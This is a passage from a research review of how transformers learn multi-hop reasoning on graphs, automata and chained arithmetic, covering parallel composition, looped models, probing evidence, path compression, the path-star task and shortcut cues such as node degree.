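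Many of the merges fell short of doubling because they didn't use the largest sets available. The models had more layers than their training graphs required, so they could solve those graphs without making each merge as large as possible. This may be why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

Accuracy also depended on the training graphs. Ordinary random graphs rarely require a long search, and a model trained on them had low accuracy on searches of only five steps. A model trained on every search length equally often was nearly perfect. Even with balanced data, fewer training runs succeeded as the graphs grew, and larger models didn't solve the problem. When the models could write out the nodes they had visited, three layers were enough to learn the task, but large graphs remained difficult.

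### How far a given number of layers can reach

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, worked out how many hops parallel composition could cover if nothing went wrong in training. They assume that the first layer pairs the two nodes of each edge, and that in every later layer, each position collects everything held by any earlier position that shares a node with it. The last token in the prompt names the node where the chain starts.

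When a three-layer network follows the walk from A, the last token gets B from the edge A–B in the second layer. In the same layer, the edges B–C and C–D combine elsewhere in the prompt. In the third layer, the last token uses B to find the combined segment and gets D, three hops from A.

A fourth hop is possible if the prompt lists C–D after both B–C and D–E. Attention in these models can only draw on earlier positions, so this order lets the C–D position collect the other two edges in the second layer and hold the whole path from B to E. The last token then gets E in the third layer. In any other order, no single position holds the whole path before the third layer.

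For L layers, the guaranteed reach is 2^(L−1) − 1 hops, and the greatest possible reach is (3^(L−1) − 1)/2.

| Layers | One hop per layer | Parallel, any order of edges | Parallel, best order of edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 6 | 5 | 31 | 121 |

These limits assume that the vectors are wide enough to hold everything the network collects. They describe what a network could do, and training may find a worse solution. By this count, six layers are enough for any path in a 16-node tree, yet Brinkmann's six-layer model still guessed on some of the long paths.

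Tian and colleagues tested the prediction on three-layer models, using edges that had not appeared in training. Accuracy was perfect at three hops, 46.1% at four and 25.1% at five. On four-hop questions, it was about 90% when the edges came in the helpful order and about 20% when they didn't. A random order is helpful a third of the time, which would give an overall accuracy of about 43%, close to the measured 46.1%. A three-layer model that covered one hop per layer could only reach two hops, so the perfect score at three suggests that these models did not work that way.

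The saving is not limited to graphs. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied automata, which are machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read a sequence of inputs. The state after input t is

q(t) = δ(q(t−1), σ(t)),

where σ(t) is the input and δ is the rule for changing state. Each state depends on the previous one, so it looks as if a network must go through them in order.

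A parallel "shortcut" avoids this, because the network can combine inputs before it knows the current state. Each input acts as a table giving the next state for every possible current state. The network merges neighbouring tables into tables that cover two inputs, then merges those into tables that cover four, and so on. For 100 inputs this takes seven rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any automaton, a transformer can do this with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length and a width that depends only on the number of states.

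They then trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. The models saw at most a million sequences, far too few to memorise the answers, and a 16-layer model can't get through 100 inputs if each layer handles only one. So the models must have learned a parallel method, although in most cases the researchers didn't work out which one.

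### When training produces one hop per layer

A model can learn the slower method even if parallel composition needs fewer layers. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) observed this in a three-layer transformer with one head per layer. They trained it on prompts that mixed the edges of five separate two-hop chains. The question named the start of one chain, and the model had to output its end. The other four chains were distractors.

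For about the first 400 training steps, the model learned only to pick one of the five end nodes roughly at random. It could tell end nodes from middle nodes because a middle node appears twice in the prompt, as the target of one edge and the source of another. These two appearances cancelled out in the model's output, leaving only the end nodes. This is the dead-end cue again, and with five chains it gives the right answer about one time in five.

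Around training step 800, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The model's first layer now paired up the edges, its second found the middle node of the chain in question, and its third used that node to find the end. The feed-forward networks contributed almost nothing, since skipping them left accuracy nearly unchanged.

Guo and colleagues contrast this sequential method with a parallel one, in which the end node's position collects the start of its own chain in the second layer, so that the question can match it directly in the third. They observed only the sequential method and conclude that models are prone to learn it. This may not hold for longer chains. At two hops both methods need three layers, so the parallel one has no advantage. At three hops the parallel method needs fewer layers, and the three-layer models trained by Tian and colleagues must have used something faster than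 one hop per layer.

To connect the mechanism to the jump in accuracy, Guo and colleagues built a three-parameter simulation that contains only the sequential method. It improved abruptly even though it had no guessing phase. This makes their explanation plausible, but it is weaker evidence than an intervention on the transformer. They also found that a single distractor halved the probability that Llama 2 7B assigned to the right answer. After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distractor, the model did well even on prompts with four distractors. This fits a switch from guessing to following the chain, but the evidence is only behavioural.

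An informal experiment in 2026 suggests that whether a model learns the ordered method can depend on the choice of loss. The task was to combine a sequence of elements from D3, the group of six rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. The order of the elements matters, and the running product after each one serves as an intermediate node. A model could learn the 36 products of two elements and apply them repeatedly, or memorise the answers to all 46,656 possible sequences of six elements.

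Standard transformers memorised when trained with the usual loss, which covers every token. In an eight-layer model trained this way, the intermediate products were never readable above chance, and the answer began to emerge by layer 3, too early for the model to have carried out six steps in order. When the loss covered only the answer, looped transformers, which reuse the same layers several times, usually learned to carry out the steps in order. Standard transformers learned a partial version of this method in some runs, confined to their last three layers.

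The best training method for a standard transformer gave longer sequences more weight, used the answer-only loss until accuracy was perfect, and then switched to the usual loss. In an eight-layer model trained this way, the products became readable at layers 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5, although the second was barely above chance. This is close to one step per layer, though at least one step probably combined two. The experimenter also erased the vectors at the intermediate positions. Erasing them at the layer where the ordered method would need them ruined this model's accuracy but not the memorising model's. Erasing them after that layer did not reduce either model's accuracy.

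Models trained with the usual loss can still learn ordered steps. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) found such steps in *Inside the Loop*, where they applied that loss to every token. Their prompts list the edges of a 16-node cycle in random order, and the model has to report the node a given number of hops from the start. The cycle changes with every prompt, and there are over a trillion possible cycles, so the model can't memorise the answers. That difference from the D3 experiment may explain why the usual loss worked here and not there.

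At one learning rate, a looped transformer that ran a block of four layers eight times solved the task in all five training runs. At the same rate, a standard transformer with 32 separate layers and eight times as many parameters solved it in none. At a lower rate, the standard model succeeded in four of five runs, so its earlier failures came partly from the training settings.

The two models solved the task differently. On four-hop questions, the looped model's intermediate nodes became readable a few layers apart, and the answer was readable by layer 16. In the standard model, probes found only the start node in the first 25 layers, then all three intermediate nodes and the answer became readable between layers 26 and 30. The model may have followed the whole path quickly in those late layers, or earlier layers may have already joined segments elsewhere in the prompt, which the probes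 would miss because they read only the position just before the answer. When Sesodia and colleagues added a loss at three intermediate layers, the standard model solved the task in two of five runs at the higher learning rate, and its steps spread out across the layers. Other methods train a model to carry out steps internally by gradually removing them from its written chains.

### How many hops one pass can cover

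Looped transformers pass their vectors through the same layers repeatedly, so researchers can measure how far the computation advances with each loop. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, measured this on sequences of permutations, where the model had to give the running product at every position. In the looped models that learned the task, the run of correct answers grew from the start of the sequence by a constant number of positions per loop.

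That number depended on how many loops the model had in training. For sequences of permutations of four objects, models with a block of only two layers behaved as follows:

| Loops allowed in training | Positions solved per loop |
|---|---|
| Twice the sequence length | 0.51 |
| Equal to the sequence length | 1.00 |
| Half the sequence length | 2.00 |
| A quarter of the sequence length | 4.00 |

The models worked through the steps about as fast as training required. An experimenter can therefore produce one step per pass by allowing one loop per step, and this pace is not a fixed property of the network. Standard transformers learned a parallel method on the same kind of task. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the looped models sharing weights between loops, which favours repeating one operation.

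Extra loops at test time improved accuracy up to a point. For some models trained with a number of loops that grew only logarithmically with sequence length, accuracy on sequences of 32 permutations rose from 38% with four loops to 97% with 16, then fell to 78% with 48.

Results are similar when the graph is stored in the weights, although hidden steps are harder to learn there. Standard transformers can look up stored facts layer by layer, but the training data they need grows steeply with the number of hops, and some two-hop circuits appear only after very long training. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* examines a released looped model with a block of four layers. The researchers changed one intermediate node in the middle of a ten-hop chain, ran the block once more, and used a probe to look for the nodes that should follow from the change. The first two were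 the probe's top choice in 81–98% of cases and the third in 31–71%, while the change had essentially no effect on the fourth. One pass through four layers therefore covered two or three hops, fewer than one per layer.

The number of steps a single layer can carry out depends on how far its attention reaches. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) gave pretrained language models short programs such as "K = apple, B = K, D = B" and asked for the value of the last variable. Thirteen standard models could reliably follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines, however many layers they had. Adding a small trained adjustment at one layer of Qwen3-8B, without changing its original weights, raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%.

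They used probes to find how far into a 16-line chain the model had worked out which chain each line belonged to. Without the adjustment, this stopped at line 4. With it, the model had reached line 5 after layer 16, and lines 6, 6, 8, 9, 13 and 16 after the next six layers. Over the same layers, attention's reach up the chain grew from two lines to seven, and no layer advanced by more lines than its attention could reach. Late layers could cover three or four hops each, while some earlier ones covered one or none. This is faster than one hop per layer but slower than doubling.

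The links between neighbouring lines remained essential. When Jin and colleagues blocked, in layers 14–22, each line's attention to the line it refers to, accuracy fell to chance, even on six-line chains. Blocking the same links in later layers made almost no difference. In small looped transformers that they trained from scratch on these programs, the advance in each layer matched the reach of attention in 108 of 165 cases, was smaller in 49 and was larger in eight.

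### Whether the model uses the nodes that a probe finds

Much of the evidence for ordered steps starts with a probe that finds node B, then C, then D. A node can remain readable long after the model no longer uses it. In the released model with stored facts, earlier nodes were still readable after later ones had appeared, but in a version trained with a varying number of loops, they became less readable.

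To test whether the released model uses such nodes, the researchers took a ten-hop chain and replaced only the part of one vector that identified the current node. They took the replacement from a chain with a different start but the same remaining relations. After all six loops, the model gave the answer implied by the new node in 79–99% of cases, depending on when they made the change. A random change of the same size had far less effect, except in the first loop, where it produced the new answer about half the time.

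Two further results indicate that the vector carried the intermediate node rather than the final answer. The new answer almost never appeared before the fifth loop, even when the replacement was made much earlier. And when the replacement vector came from a chain that had reached the same node by a different route, the model kept its original answer in more than 99.5% of cases. Sesodia and colleagues also redirected answers by patching, in a setup where the prompt contained the graph. In these looped models, at least some hidden steps are real steps toward the answer.

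A model can also reach the right answer without computing any intermediate states. One of the automata that Liu and colleagues studied tracks parity, or whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. A step-by-step computation flips the state at each 1, but a single layer can instead add up all the 1s at once and check whether the total is odd. This never produces the running states B, C and D in any order, so no probe could show the model using them.

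Liu and colleagues trained transformers on sequences in which about half the inputs were ones, then changed the proportion. Accuracy dropped and was lower for totals that had been rare in training, as one would expect if the models were counting the ones. Accuracy also dropped sharply on longer sequences. Transformers that wrote out each state, with attention that favoured recent tokens, remained perfectly accurate in both tests.

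## The view that written chains lose steps

Experiments show that models trained only on complete, correct chains can still write faulty ones in two ways. Some models learn to write valid paths but start to skip nodes as training continues, even though their training data still contains every step. Others use only real edges but head towards the wrong goal, because they never learned in training how to choose the first node.

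### Paths that get worse with more training

Dai and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on fixed graphs, whose edges the models stored in their weights, and continued training long after the models could do the task. Each graph had 1,000 nodes divided into communities, with edges more likely within communities than between them. They listed the shortest paths between nodes, trained on 90% of them and tested on the rest. They dropped any test path whose nodes appeared in the same order in a training path, so the models had to combine known edges in new ways.

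The input gives the start and the goal, and the model writes the path. A path counts as correct only if all its edges exist.

Accuracy was nearly perfect early on and then declined. Dai and colleagues report a fall from 0.97 to 0.85 with 50 communities and from 1.0 to 0.98 with 10. They also give averages over three runs:

| Communities | Edge probability inside a community | Edge probability between communities | Epoch 1 | Epoch 7 | Epoch 49 |
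|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.983 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.904 | 0.979 | 0.888 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.967 | 0.978 | 0.898 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.959 | 0.851 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.962 | 0.970 | 0.831 |

These averages don't quite match the text. The text links the fall to 0.98 with the graph that has an edge probability of 0.6 inside communities, but 0.98 fits the row for 0.3. The final 0.85 fits a graph with 100 communities, since both graphs with 50 ended at about 0.89 or 0.90. Elsewhere the text describes a 1,000-node graph with 1,000 communities, which would leave every node alone in its community, so they probably meant 100. It is also unclear whether epoch 49 means 49 passes through the data or 343, because they equate one step on their epoch scale with seven passes. Xinnan Dai, the paper's first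 author, calls it "a bit rushed" in a blog post about the work, *Graph for LLM (3)* (2026).

The downward trend holds despite these problems because it appears in all six graphs. The drop is tiny with 10 communities, and in one of the graphs with 50 communities, a drop of 0.09 is weak evidence because the three runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 0.14). The evidence is strongest in the graphs with 100 communities, where the drops were 0.11 and 0.14 and the runs varied little. Even there, most paths remained valid. Paths in these graphs are typically about three hops long, so an accuracy of 0.85 means around 95% of individual hops still followed real edges.

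### Where the jumps land

Dai and colleagues call the late errors path compression, because the model treats a node several hops away as a direct neighbour. To track it, they divide the length of the written path by the length of the correct one. A ratio below 1 means the model wrote too few hops.

A shorter path is always an error in this setup. If the shortest route from A to E takes four hops, a path that gets from A to E in three must contain a false edge. The preference for short paths that Khona and colleagues found is different, because their graphs could contain valid shorter routes. The ratio is still an imperfect measure, because a path that stops before the goal also lowers it, and a path with a false edge but the right number of hops leaves it at 1.

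The ratio peaked in the first or second epoch and then declined in all three architectures tested (LLaMA-2, Qwen-2 and Mixtral). Adding layers didn't prevent the decline, and shallower models compressed less. So a lack of layers to compute the nodes probably wasn't why the models skipped them.

In one graph, the most common error was a move to a node three hops away, and the share of such errors grew during training. Only the growth is good evidence of compression. If that graph had 100 communities, a typical node would have about 11 direct successors, roughly 110 nodes two hops away and roughly 600 three hops away. A wrong node picked at random would therefore usually be three hops away too. Most goals are also about three hops from the start, so some of these jumps may go straight to the goal.

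Dai and colleagues also conclude that the jumps skip nodes with few outgoing edges and land on hubs, which have many, but the measured shift is small. In one graph, as accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.80, the average number of outgoing edges of the wrongly chosen nodes rose from 0.06 standard deviations below the graph's mean to 0.025 above it, so the typical wrong node was still almost average late in training. Community structure seems to matter more. Jumps often bypass the bridge nodes that connect communities, and graphs with few, dense and well-separated communities were least affected.

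### Mixing one hop with several

The proposed cause is that the model learns which nodes tend to occur near each other in the training paths, as well as which ones are adjacent. Dai and colleagues express this as a mixture:

P(y | x) = λ1 T(x, y) + λ2 T^2(x, y) + … + λK T^K(x, y).

Here T(x, y) is the probability that one random step along an edge leads from x to y, T^2(x, y) is the probability that two random steps do, and so on. The weights λ1, λ2, ... set how much each number of steps counts.

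Suppose the weights are 0.8 for one hop and 0.2 for two. The current node has ten successors, so one random step leads to each with probability 0.1. Five of these lead only to the same hub, so two random steps end at the hub with probability 0.5. A true neighbour scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, while the hub scores 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A model that outputs the most probable node will jump to the hub, although no edge leads there from the current node.

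In general, a node two hops away beats a true neighbour if

λ2 / λ1 > 1 / Σ (1 / outdeg(m)),

where the sum runs over the intermediate nodes m that connect the current node to it, and outdeg(m) is the number of edges leaving m. In the example the sum is 5, so the threshold is 0.2, and the ratio of the weights is 0.25.

This condition is much harder to meet in the graphs that Dai and colleagues used. With about 11 outgoing edges per node and a single intermediate node, λ2 would have to be about 11 times as large as λ1. For a jump along a single three-hop route, λ3 would have to be more than 100 times as large as λ1. The number of edges leaving the hub doesn't appear in the condition, so the mixture doesn't explain a preference for hubs with many outgoing edges. The mixture also takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why the influence of distant nodes would grow during training.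 The loss should push λ2 towards zero, because the next token in the training paths is always a direct neighbour.

The formula's biggest omission is the goal, even though Dai and colleagues point out that the best next node depends on both the goal and the current node. Their transformers always see the goal, and including it in the formula could make jumps much easier. Suppose five equally short routes lead from A to E, each through a different first node, and all of them then pass through C. Given the goal, each first node has a probability of 0.2, while C is certain to come second. With the same weights as before, each first node scores 0.16 and C scores 0.20, so the model would skip the first node even without a hub.

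A model can also write a false edge when a high goal entry alone outweighs the missing edge, as in *ALPINE*. But Wang and colleagues also found there that the average gap between the edge entries for real and missing edges kept growing until training converged. Longer training therefore made that part of the model better at telling real edges from false ones, which is hard to reconcile with a general drift towards compression.

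### Stories and attempts at repair

To see whether compression also occurs in ordinary text, Dai and colleagues turned a 500-node graph into stories. Each node became a person and each edge one of 40 relations, such as friend or coworker. For each path, the language model Gemini-2.5-lite wrote a story of about 80 words. The researchers trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on these stories. They then gave each model a person's name and checked whether the people in the story it generated followed the order of the path.

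The length ratio was highest early in training, when the training and validation losses were already low, and then settled at a lower level regardless of the number of layers. A four-layer model trained on real documents showed a similar pattern. These results show that a low loss doesn't guarantee the best recall of the relations, but they are weaker evidence for false edges because the prompt names no goal, so a story can have a low ratio just by ending after fewer people.

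Dai and colleagues also tried to repair models that had begun to compress. They first trained on half of the valid paths in a graph with ten communities. Accuracy was 0.85 after epoch 1, 0.75 after epoch 3 and 0.68 after epoch 6. From each of these points, they continued training on a fifth of the paths, using either paths the model had already seen or new ones.

Ordinary fine-tuning, meaning more next-token training on correct paths, raised accuracy by up to about 0.2, but it was unstable and sometimes made the most compressed model much worse. Reinforcement learning with PPO, a method that updates the model according to rewards for its own outputs, raised accuracy by up to about 0.3 and worked about as well with old paths as with new ones. PPO had an advantage because it rewarded the model for writing real edges, which is also what the accuracy test measures. Still, the result shows that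 the damage is at least partly reversible.

### A wrong turn at the first node

Path compression appears late in training, whereas the problem in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star task starts early. In this task, several equally long arms leave one start node, and the model must write the arm that ends at the goal. Teacher forcing lets the model copy each node after the first from an edge in the prompt, so it never learns to choose the right arm.

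For example, a graph might have two arms, A–B–C–D–E and A–F–G–H–I, with E as the goal. Copying works for C, D and E, but not for B, because edges lead from A to both B and F. A model that has learned only the copying rule can at best give B and F a probability of one half each. Its loss is then log 2 on B and zero on the other three nodes.

To lower the loss further, the model has to trace the arm back from E through D and C to B, and only the loss on B trains it to do this. Partial progress doesn't lower the loss, because a model that traces the first edge correctly but gets a later one wrong still picks B no more often than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that training therefore has to search through all combinations of operations. With ten candidate operations at each of four steps, there are 10,000 combinations, and only one lowers the loss.

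They checked this account by making trained models start on a randomly chosen arm. In nearly all the graphs, the models followed that arm to its end almost 100% of the time, whether or not the goal was there. When the models chose the arm themselves, they did no better than chance. Training some models for as many as 500 epochs didn't help, nor did starting from the pretrained model GPT-2 large or switching to Mamba, a recurrent architecture. The models' incorrect chains end in the wrong place, but they have no missing nodes or false edges.

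In another test, the researchers replaced each of the correct earlier nodes with the same uninformative token during training, so the model could not copy from them. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, some models learned the task and solved new examples. In the case the researchers tracked node by node, accuracy rose first for the nodes nearest the goal, as one would expect if the model was learning to work backwards.

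### Too much help and too little practice

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that models fail because they never learn from shorter versions of the tracing problem, so copying may not be the root cause. The training data give too much help with every node after the first, so the model has to learn the full-length problem all at once.

Frydenlund used small eight-layer transformers and generated new graphs throughout training, 100 million examples in all. The models still failed at the standard task, even on graphs with only nine nodes. Several changes to the training made it learnable:

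| Change to the training | Easier practice it provides |
|---|---|
| Hide or replace some of the correct earlier nodes | With B hidden, the model can trace back from E only as far as C |
| At each step, rank all the remaining nodes of the arm | The model has to predict nodes several hops ahead |
| Train on branching trees, test on path-stars | The model makes several choices in each example |
| Name any node on the arm as the goal | The model can trace back from C or D |
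| Vary the length of the arms | The model can trace back along a short arm |

The last two changes leave the copying rule fully available, and models still learned to choose the right arm. Copying alone therefore can't explain the failure.

Another of Frydenlund's experiments suggests that the difficulty lies in tracing the arm and has little to do with choosing between arms. Before answering, the model had to list each arm's first node together with its last. Only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could identify both sets of nodes and sort one of them, but usually couldn't match a first node to the end of its own arm. Matching them requires the model to follow the edges internally before writing the result, but not to choose between arms.

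Bachmann and Nagarajan suggested that the same failure might affect harder planning tasks, such as writing a story whose ending depends on an earlier event. Frydenlund considers this unlikely, because richer tasks naturally contain easier subproblems. But the remedies worked only on small graphs, and all of them failed as the arms became longer or more numerous. Some were also fragile. Naming any node on the arm as the goal, for example, worked in only 3 of 20 runs when training conditions were closer to the original ones. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that next-token training can teach this kind of lookahead if the data include suitable practice.

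Other researchers have changed what the model predicts. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), an ordinary next-token model stayed at chance accuracy on stars with five arms, while several diffusion models, which can fill in hidden tokens out of order, were almost perfectly accurate. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports success from predicting several tokens at once, including on a star with two arms and five nodes. The method may not extend to larger stars. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), multi-token prediction failed on some graphs, while training a model to predict its own next internal state succeeded on all of them.

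### The same star stored in the weights

The path-star task becomes much easier when the model has memorised the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) used one large path-star graph for all their training and test questions. They trained the model on every edge separately, in both directions, and on writing the full paths to some of the goals. They then tested it on the remaining paths, none of which it had seen in full.

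Transformers succeeded on graphs with tens of thousands of nodes and arms of six to ten hops, with accuracy that was perfect in some cases and far above chance in others. They could even learn the hardest part, predicting the first node, by itself. Models trained only on the edges and on the first node of 75% of the paths predicted the first node of the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy. By the search argument, this should have been practically impossible, because the loss provided no training signal about the hops in between.

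The model doesn't seem to need those hops. During training, the vectors for nodes on the same arm moved closer together, so the model could choose as its first node the one whose vector was most similar to the goal's. This single comparison replaces up to ten backward lookups. Khona and colleagues found similar learned distances, but here they developed even when the model had trained only on individual edges. In support of this explanation, models failed when the researchers froze the nodes' initial vectors, which prevented this arrangement from forming. A model can therefore write a complete chain without first tracing it in hidden steps.

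The same kind of memory might also contribute to path compression. If nodes several hops apart have similar vectors, the model may treat them as neighbours, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that such storage could produce false associations. The timing is also consistent with this explanation. On very small graphs, a plain lookup table of edges could form in two training steps, whereas the map took about 100. If larger graphs behave similarly, a model could learn the real edges first and later begin to confuse them with longer connections. This is still a conjecture, because the path-star experiments didn't look for skipped nodes in graphs with communities.

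### Whether repeated training is to blame

Dai and colleagues attribute path compression to overfitting, and some of their other results support this. When the graph was in the prompt and the model had only 0.1% of the training examples (about 4,000), its paths gradually began to include edges that didn't exist even in the full graph. Accuracy also fell much further in the repair experiment, where the model saw only half the paths, than it did on the other graphs with ten communities. But the graph in the repair experiment also had fewer edges inside its communities, so the amount of data may not be the only reason.

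Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) provide clearer evidence in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They trained a one-layer transformer on paths in a 100-node graph, then continued training it in two ways. More training on the same paths steadily lowered its accuracy on new pairs of nodes, while reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for writing correct paths raised it.

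They also prove that, with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, the basic form of this reinforcement learning has the same loss as next-token training on the model's own correct paths. The advantage must therefore come largely from the new paths the model finds. But without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the model eventually wrote only one path for each pair, and its accuracy on new pairs started to fall again.

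Their theory suggests why repetition might do harm. It assumes that the model's choice depends only on the current node and the goal. If a combination of the two never occurred in training, the model's prediction for it doesn't affect the training loss. Further training can therefore make the model's answers to new questions better or worse. The theory allows false edges to increase, but doesn't predict that they will, or that they will skip nodes.

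More varied data can keep false edges rare. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, keeping the probability of invalid tokens below 5% required about 105 × |E|^0.45 training paths, where |E| is the number of edges. This comes to about 2,350 paths for a graph with 1,000 edges and 6,600 for one with 10,000. The task was easier in one respect, because the next move depended only on recent tokens and not on a named goal.

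Repetition can't explain the path-star failure, which persisted when Frydenlund supplied new graphs throughout training. Repetition is the leading explanation for path compression, but Dai and colleagues couldn't separate its effect from that of training length. Their training sets already contained 90% of the shortest paths in each graph, so they had almost no new ones to add. A graph with far more paths would allow a direct test, with one model trained on a fixed set and another on a new path at every step. If false edges increased equally in both, repetition would not be the cause.

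## The view that correct answers often come from statistical cues

On this view, much of what looks like hidden reasoning comes from statistical cues in the question. A model that answers directly can lower its training loss by using any such cue, and it writes no steps that would reveal this. The evidence comes mainly from tests in which the cue and the chain lead to different answers.

### Adding up the numbers

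Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on chained arithmetic problems. The first step combines two numbers, and each later step combines a new number with the previous result, always by addition or subtraction. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap around at 23 and every number fits in one token. The training problems had up to five steps, and the model had to output the final value directly.

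When the premises always came in the order of the calculation, the model was 100% accurate on new problems of up to five steps, 99% on six and nearly 90% on seven. It also seems to have computed the intermediate results. In one patching test, the researchers changed the numbers in the first two steps. The effect of the change faded from the third step on if the second step's result stayed the same, but persisted if that result changed, so the model was using that result in the later steps and not the original numbers. In another test, the model lost all its accuracy when each token could attend only to the current step, and recovered quickly once tokens could also attend to those in the previous step.

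But a fixed order makes the task easier, because the variable in each step always comes from the step just before. The model never has to find it by name. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the premises in training, accuracy on five-step problems was only 37–43%, and it depended heavily on how many steps subtracted a variable from a number. On shuffled test problems, the results were as follows:

| Variables subtracted | Three steps | Four steps | Five steps |
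|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 9% |
| 2 | 26% | 8% | 3% |
| 3 | – | 8% | 2% |
| 4 | – | – | 2% |

A random guess is right about 4% of the time.

Their example shows what probably went wrong. Suppose m = 16 − 5, z = 11 − m and b = z + 22. Working step by step gives m = 11, z = 0 and b = 22. The shortcut is to add up all the numbers with the signs in front of them, which gives 16 − 5 + 11 + 22 = 44, or 21 modulo 23. This is wrong because subtracting m reverses the signs of the 16 and the 5, so the correct sum is 11 − 16 + 5 + 22 = 22. If the second premise were z = m − 11, no signs would need reversing, and the shortcut would correctly give 16 − 5 − 11 + 22 = 22.

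The order of the numbers doesn't affect this sum, which fits the finding that the order of the test premises hardly affected accuracy. A quarter of the steps after the first subtract a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems (0.75^4) contain no such step. A model that solved only those and guessed the rest would be right about 35% of the time, which also fits the overall score.

This shortcut is less crude than most cues, since it uses every number in the question and gives the right answer when no variable is subtracted. Some larger models went beyond it. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 24-layer GPT-2 on 500,000 different five-step templates. On shuffled problems, its accuracy was 81% with three subtracted variables and 44% with four. They regard this as the same failure, but adding up the numbers would almost never solve those problems, so the model must have learned at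 least part of how subtraction works. GPT-4o, a large model from 2024, showed a similar weakness when it had to answer directly. Its accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when both later steps subtracted a variable.

### Counting edges at the two ends

In graphs, the simplest cue is a node's degree, the number of edges it has. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, gave a transformer random directed graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges and asked whether a path led from one node to another. The two nodes were one to four hops apart in half the questions and unconnected in the rest. The model was about 80% accurate, getting all the connected pairs right but only about 60% of the unconnected ones.

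A rule that doesn't follow any path does just as well. It answers "not connected" if the start has no outgoing edge or the goal has no incoming edge, and "connected" otherwise. The rule is right about every connected pair, because a path has to leave the start and enter the goal. In a random graph of this size, a given node has no outgoing edge about 36% of the time, and no incoming edge equally often. About 59% of random pairs therefore lack at least one of the two edges, which would make the rule about 80% accurate overall. Abbe and colleagues measured 82%. They also found that when the model answered "not connected", one of these edges was almost always missing.

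They then tested the model on graphs made up entirely of cycles, where every node has one edge in and one edge out. The two nodes in each question were either on opposite sides of one cycle or in separate cycles. The model always answered "connected" and so was right half the time, even when the connected nodes were at most two hops apart. Its perfect score on connected pairs in the original test therefore came from answering "connected" by default.

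In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a more extreme case in graphs with two-way edges. A two-layer transformer had to say which pairs of nodes were connected in random 20-node graphs. It got every pair right in almost all new graphs of the same kind, but in almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. Adding layers didn't help with the chains.

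They explain this with a simplified transformer, whose weights they split into two parts. One part implements a real algorithm that joins paths by parallel composition. With L layers, it can detect connections up to 3^L hops long. The other part ignores where the edges lead and predicts that two nodes are connected if both have high degrees.

The training graphs determine which part grows. If two connected nodes are too far apart for the network to link them, only the degree part can lower the loss on that pair. If all connections are within reach, the path part can detect them alone, and the degree part mainly adds false connections between separate pieces of the graph, so training shrinks it. The farthest nodes in a ten-node chain are nine hops apart, which is the limit for two layers. The network was deep enough for the test, but its training graphs had included too many connections longer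 than that.

### A right answer that comes too early

A model that uses degree cues might still follow a path part of the way before it guesses. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) removed that possibility with a looped transformer that reuses one layer. At each pass, or thinking step, a node's vector can draw only on itself and its neighbors, so information crosses at most one edge per step. The network has to decide whether a path leads from a start to a goal, and it trains on paths of one to five hops with five to eight thinking steps.

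Chen compared losses of the form

L(α) = (1 − α) × (loss after the last step) + α × (average loss over all steps).

With α = 0, only the network's final answer counts, while with α = 1 it has to answer after every step and each answer counts equally.

| α | Accuracy on 12-hop questions after one step | Accuracy on 10-hop questions with enough steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 69.4% | 50% |
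| 1 | 65.4% | 51% |

After one step, the vectors for the start and the goal can reflect at most one edge at each end of the path, so the network has no information about at least ten of the edges in a 12-hop path. Without a cue, its accuracy should be 50%, as it was when only the final answer counted. The extra 15 to 19 percentage points must come from local features that happen to correlate with the right answer. Chen suggests the start node's degree or the graph's density but didn't test which it was.

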